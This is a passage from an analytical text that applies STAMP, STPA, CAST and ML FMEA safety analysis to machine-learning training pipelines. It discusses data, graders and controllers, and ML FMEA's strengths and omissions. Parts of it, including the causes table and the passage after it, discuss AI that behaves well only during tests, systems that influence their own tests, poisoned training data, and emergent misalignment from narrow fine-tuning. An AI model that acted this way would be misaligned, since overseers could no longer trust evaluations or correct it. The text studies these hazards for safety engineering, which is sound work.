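- The term ∇*f* acts as a process model, because it estimates how the output would respond to a small change in each parameter.
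- The whole subtracted term, η∇*L*, is the control action.

The controller is the training program that does the calculation, and the controlled process is the model.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and its output is θ times *x*. The only example has *x* = 2 and the label 6, and θ starts at 1. The output is 2, which is 4 too low, and the gradient is −4 × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises to 1.8 and the output to 3.6, and further updates bring the output close to 6. With a step size of 0.5, θ jumps to 5 and the output to 10, which is 4 too high. The next update returns θ to 1, so the output keeps alternating between 2 and 10. Both runs have the same goal, but in the second the program responds too strongly to the error. The step size is much like the tuned numbers in an industrial controller, which Leveson and Thomas class in the *STPA Handbook* as beliefs about the controlled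 process.

People often use "bad data" for two different faults, which the formula separates because data enters it as both *x* and *y*. A wrong label sets the wrong goal, so a loop that works properly still trains the model to do the wrong thing, as when the hospital algorithm learned to predict cost. A missing example leaves the loop without feedback, so if no photograph shows snow, the sum has no term for snow and no update responds to the model's mistakes there. The insecure-code experiment fits neither description well. Each update changed parameters that the model also used for other subjects, so its answers about those subjects changed although no term in the sum measured them.

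An investigator will seldom need to draw this loop. It matters if the training program had a bug or the step size made training unstable, but in the hospital case it worked as its designers intended. The outer loop is usually more informative, because there the engineers choose *D*, *L* and η, decide when to stop, and see the test results. There, *D* is part of the engineers' command to the training program.

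### Four candidates for the role of controller

The four conditions for control in *Engineering a Safer World* (a goal, a means of acting, a process model and feedback) are requirements for controlling a process effectively, so something that lacks one of them may still be a controller, as a thermostat with a broken sensor is. CAST investigators spend much of their time on controllers that lacked feedback. A better test is whether something could control the process if the missing condition were supplied, as the thermostat could with a new sensor.

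A fixed training dataset has a large effect on the model, and its labels express a goal. But it has no process model and receives no feedback, and it could not respond to feedback because its contents stay the same whatever the test results are. The dataset is therefore an influence in the handbook's sense, or the content of somebody's command, rather than a controller.

The data curator, the person or team that selects and filters the examples, is a controller of the dataset. Whether the curator also controls the trained model depends on the organisation. Curators who never learn how the model performed, as in the cases Rismani and colleagues studied, are controllers with missing feedback, because they could change their selection if they had the test results.

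The training algorithm meets all four conditions through its update rule, in the same limited way as a thermostat. However, Barrett and colleagues define a controller as a system element that makes decisions to achieve goals and provides control actions "to enforce constraints". The hospital model's training algorithm had a goal, but none of its calculations enforced a constraint on who should receive care. An analyst can draw such an algorithm as an automated controller, but its only safety responsibilities are the ones that engineers wrote into the loss function, so the explanation of an accident will usually lie with the engineers.

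An automated grader is a program that scores a model's answers during training. If the grader is itself a trained model, engineers call it a reward model. Rismani and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning agent's reward model as its control algorithm, using insulin dosing as the example. That description suits an agent that chooses each dose by comparing expected rewards. But when a language model is trained, the grader only produces a score, which the training algorithm uses to change the model's parameters. The grader is therefore a sensor, and a grader that overrates flattery provides inaccurate feedback.

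A grader becomes a controller when its score takes effect without any further decision, for example when a program deletes every training answer below a threshold. The investigator then has to find out who wrote the criteria. Carlucci and colleagues had this problem with the published safety frameworks of AI companies, which describe four automated controls, including sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but do not identify who writes the rules for each. If nobody has that job, nobody receives feedback when the rules gradually loosen, because the remaining check, code review, covers one change at a time.

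### The case for calling data a controller

The best argument for data as a controller starts from experiments in which changing only the training data changed the model's behavior. When Obermeyer's team changed only the label, the algorithm ranked the patients differently. When Betley's team kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, the broad misalignment did not appear. In ordinary software, the written program determines what a machine does, while in a learned component the data determines much of it. The argument is stronger for very large datasets. Nobody read the web pages behind a language model one by one, so an investigator who blames a curator for a particular fault may be inventing a decision that no person made.

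*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* defines controllers as technical or non-technical components that enforce constraints, such as input checks, alerts and oversight processes. Under this definition, a set of training examples in which an assistant refuses dangerous requests could count as a controller.

A dataset can determine an outcome without deciding anything. The Milstar load tape did this too, and the useful questions there were about the people who should have tested it. CAST analysts record each component's responsibilities, beliefs and context. A dataset has no responsibilities or beliefs, and any context they record for it, such as a tight collection schedule, describes the people who collected the data. An investigator also can't give a dataset a recommendation.

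I find this reply convincing for a dataset that a team chose, but less so for millions of web pages. People decided to train on text that nobody had read, and people chose the filters, but they could not have known which passages would matter. The insecure-code results suggest that even a careful reader might not have known. The right finding may then be that nobody could have controlled the behaviour through the choice of data alone, so control had to come from tests and the release decision. An analyst who put "the data" in the controller's box would probably miss that.

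In active learning, the program that estimates where the current model is weak and picks the examples to train on next is a controller. It has a goal, affects what the model learns, and receives the results. Its control action is supplying the chosen examples.

### Which proposed causes are new?

If the four types of unsafe control action are complete, any new cause must be a new reason why one of them occurs. The table gives a verdict on each proposal. The last row is an experimental finding that nobody proposed as a STAMP category, but it is a strong candidate.

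| Proposed cause | Nearest existing factor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, invalid, incomplete or perturbed actions (DeepSTPA) | The "provided" type; for "perturbed", disturbances or inaccurate feedback | Refines it, with overlaps |
| "ML model" as a type of cause beside hardware and software (DeepSTPA) | Control algorithm and process model | Already there |
| Malfunctions, poor design decisions, failures of coordination (PHASE) | Flawed algorithms, wrong process models, missing instructions | Already there |
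| No feedback between the makers and users of a dataset (PHASE) | Missing feedback | Already there, but easy to overlook |
| Capabilities that change over time (PHASE) | Asynchronous evolution | Already there |
| A label or reward that differs from the intended goal | Wrong instructions from above; wrong process model | Refines it |
| A learned goal that differs from a correct reward | Flaw in the creation of the algorithm | Refines it |
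| Good behaviour only during tests | Inaccurate feedback | New for machines |
| Poisoned training data | Wrong information, supplied by an attacker | Already there |
| A system that influences its own tests or training data | Inaccurate feedback | Refines it |
| Narrow training with broad effects | Flaw in the creation of the algorithm | New mechanism in an old category |

The category "ML model" may do some harm, because an investigator who files a fault under it could easily end up with a list of remedies that gives nobody a responsibility. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* has such a list. It counts a gap between the network's estimate of the best available reward and the true maximum as one of the braking agent's unsafe control actions, but in STAMP this is a false belief and belongs in the process model. The proposed causes include weak generalisation and rewards that seldom occur.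 The remedies are all changes to the training method, and one of them, replaying past experiences, was already part of the agent.

When a network learns a goal that differs from a correct reward, the flaw fits Leveson and Thomas's entry on implementations that depart from their specification, with the reward as the specification and the trained network as the implementation. Engineers can compare ordinary code with its specification, but nobody can yet reliably read a learned goal from a network's parameters, so the investigator has to infer it mostly from behaviour.

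An AI that behaves well only during tests comes closest to being a new cause. Leveson's entry on inaccurate feedback already covers false reports, and STAMP also deals with people, who behave better when they are inspected. Barrett and colleagues point out that people and AI can both deceive, but warn that AI deception may differ in kind because of its speed and scale. They also consider an AI that has its own model of the person controlling it, which a valve does not have. An engineer can check a faulty sensor against another one, but repeating a test that the AI recognises will give the same false result.

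The controlled process should not be able to change how it is measured. The general entry on feedback does not spell out this requirement, which arises when a system influences its own tests.

Narrow training with broad effects fits on Leveson's list, but it is unusual because the data has no obvious connection with the harm. An investigator who traces dangerous medical advice back through the pipeline finds insecure code in the training data, and only an experiment can show that the code caused the advice.

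### Does STAMP need an extension?

Most of the verdicts support the view that the basic control loop does not need extending for learned components. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the loop as a good model of both software and human behaviour in accidents, and a learned component has something in common with each. DeepSTPA, which extends STPA, takes more work than the ordinary method, and its subtypes overlap, so two analysts can file the same fault in different places.

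The opposing view is about how analysts apply the theory, not the theory itself. Analysts do overlook the pipeline. Most studies in the DeepSTPA survey left out development, Barrett and colleagues did too, and Walsh and Schulker left out testing. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* goes further and claims that the original STPA cannot identify faults such as an incomplete reward function unless the analyst models the development stages. Its evidence is a comparison with an earlier analysis of a braking system. The diagram in that analysis had only sensors, a controller and actuators, so the analysis could hardly have identified an unsafe control action by developers. The comparison therefore supports drawing the development side, which Leveson's 2012 diagram already includes, but it is much weaker evidence for the new subtypes.

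New categories of causes may not be enough to make analysts examine the training pipeline. The slides on the drone wargame named poisoned training data as a threat, but the diagram left out the people who did the training, and none of the attacks on the slides used poisoned data. I think adding boxes to the control structure for the data team, the training team and the people who approve releases would help an investigation more than a longer list of causes, although one exercise is not much evidence.

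### ML FMEA, a list without controllers

Engineers can also name the stages of the pipeline without drawing a control structure. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, they list the ways each part of a design could fail. In a process FMEA, they do the same for each step of a process, usually in a factory. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply this to building a machine learning model in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops autonomous vehicles.

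Their pipeline has eleven steps, from requesting data through collection, checking, training and deployment to analysing feedback from use. For each step, a template lists possible failures, their causes and the known good practices that might prevent them. The team then rates each failure for severity (*S*), how often it occurs (*O*) and how hard it is to detect (*D*), and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number:

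$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

Failures with high numbers get attention first, but multiplying the ratings can hide important differences. On the usual ten-point scales, a fatal fault (10) that seldom occurs (2) and is fairly hard to detect (5) scores 100, the same as a trivial fault (2) that occurs constantly (10) and is just as hard to detect (5).

This list would have helped with the track model, because a team that worked through two of its entries would probably have asked about snow. According to one entry, slow data requests can leave a model with outdated data, for example after a change of season, and the team should specify conditions such as season, time of day and precipitation. According to the other, an unrepresentative test set gives a false sense of reliability.

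Schmitt and colleagues also describe details that control diagrams tend to skip. Two sensors on a vehicle may be out of sync, so a picture and a distance reading in the same training example come from different moments. Dust on a lens, a lost data packet or a firmware update can also spoil examples. An STPA analyst without experience of such systems is unlikely to think of these problems.

Some of the advice is weaker. The remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm is to optimise its settings automatically, which may leave the wrong algorithm in place. Validation comes after deployment in the numbered steps. This order is odd, even though the deployment step requires a model to meet performance thresholds first, and STPA's category for actions in the wrong order would prompt an analyst to ask about it.

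The main omission from the ML FMEA template is the people who make the decisions. It has a column for the owner of each recommended action, whereas the recommendations in the hospital analysis had no owners. But it has no column for who made the original choice, what that person believed, or who received the test results. The last step includes a warning against ignoring user feedback. In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its users' feedback both as a reward and as a test, so a team there could have marked that entry as done. The damage also seems to have come from several changes in combination, which no single row would cover. Carlucci and colleagues set FMEA aside for a similar reason, because it catalogues the failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that arise from interactions. ML FMEA lists steps instead of components, but the team still rates each row separately.

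Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The ML FMEA in Action*, revised the method after applying it. They added a step for constructing the labels or reward signals. The original eleven steps didn't include one, so the hospital engineers' choice of cost would have had no obvious row. They also added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system, much as STPA analysts do at the start. They wrote new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection because the traditional ratings had proved ambiguous for machine learning. They also matched the method's documents to the requirements of several safety standards for vehicles and AI, which should help teams that need certification. They call the revised method "proven" and illustrate the new steps with autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. These examples show that people can use the method,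 but a trial against another method would be better evidence that it works.

*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to the same three parts of text-to-image development, including the processing of training data and an artist's use of the model. Both analyses drew on the same interviews and workshops, so the comparison is fairer than DeepSTPA's. The STPA analysis produced unsafe control actions with corresponding safety requirements. A CAST investigator could turn such a requirement into a recommendation more easily than they could an FMEA risk priority number.

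List length is not a good reason to choose one method over another, because long lists are now cheap to produce. For the trail recommender, researchers used GPT-4o to help identify 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. After they merged similar hazards, 50 remained.

For CAST, the natural use of ML FMEA is as a source of questions in the third step. Schmitt and colleagues suggested in 2025 that teams could go back to the template after a failure in the field, and they did not intend it as a stand-alone tool. An investigator can take a row that matches the evidence, such as the unrepresentative test set, and turn it into a statement with a source and a context:

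> The evaluation staff test the track model only on summer photographs, even though trains will depend on it in winter, so trains cross cracked rails at full speed.

The investigator can then ask what the staff believed about the photographs and who could have told them otherwise, questions the template does not include.

Before 2025, neither method would have given much warning about fine-tuning on insecure code. The team got the examples it had asked for and the model learned the task, so the rows on data and training would have looked satisfactory. An STPA analyst might at least have noticed that nobody compared the model's ordinary answers before release. Schmitt and colleagues expect teams to update the template after failures, and teams could now easily add a row on narrow fine-tuning. The company would still need somebody with the authority to stop a release if the comparison turned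 out badly.
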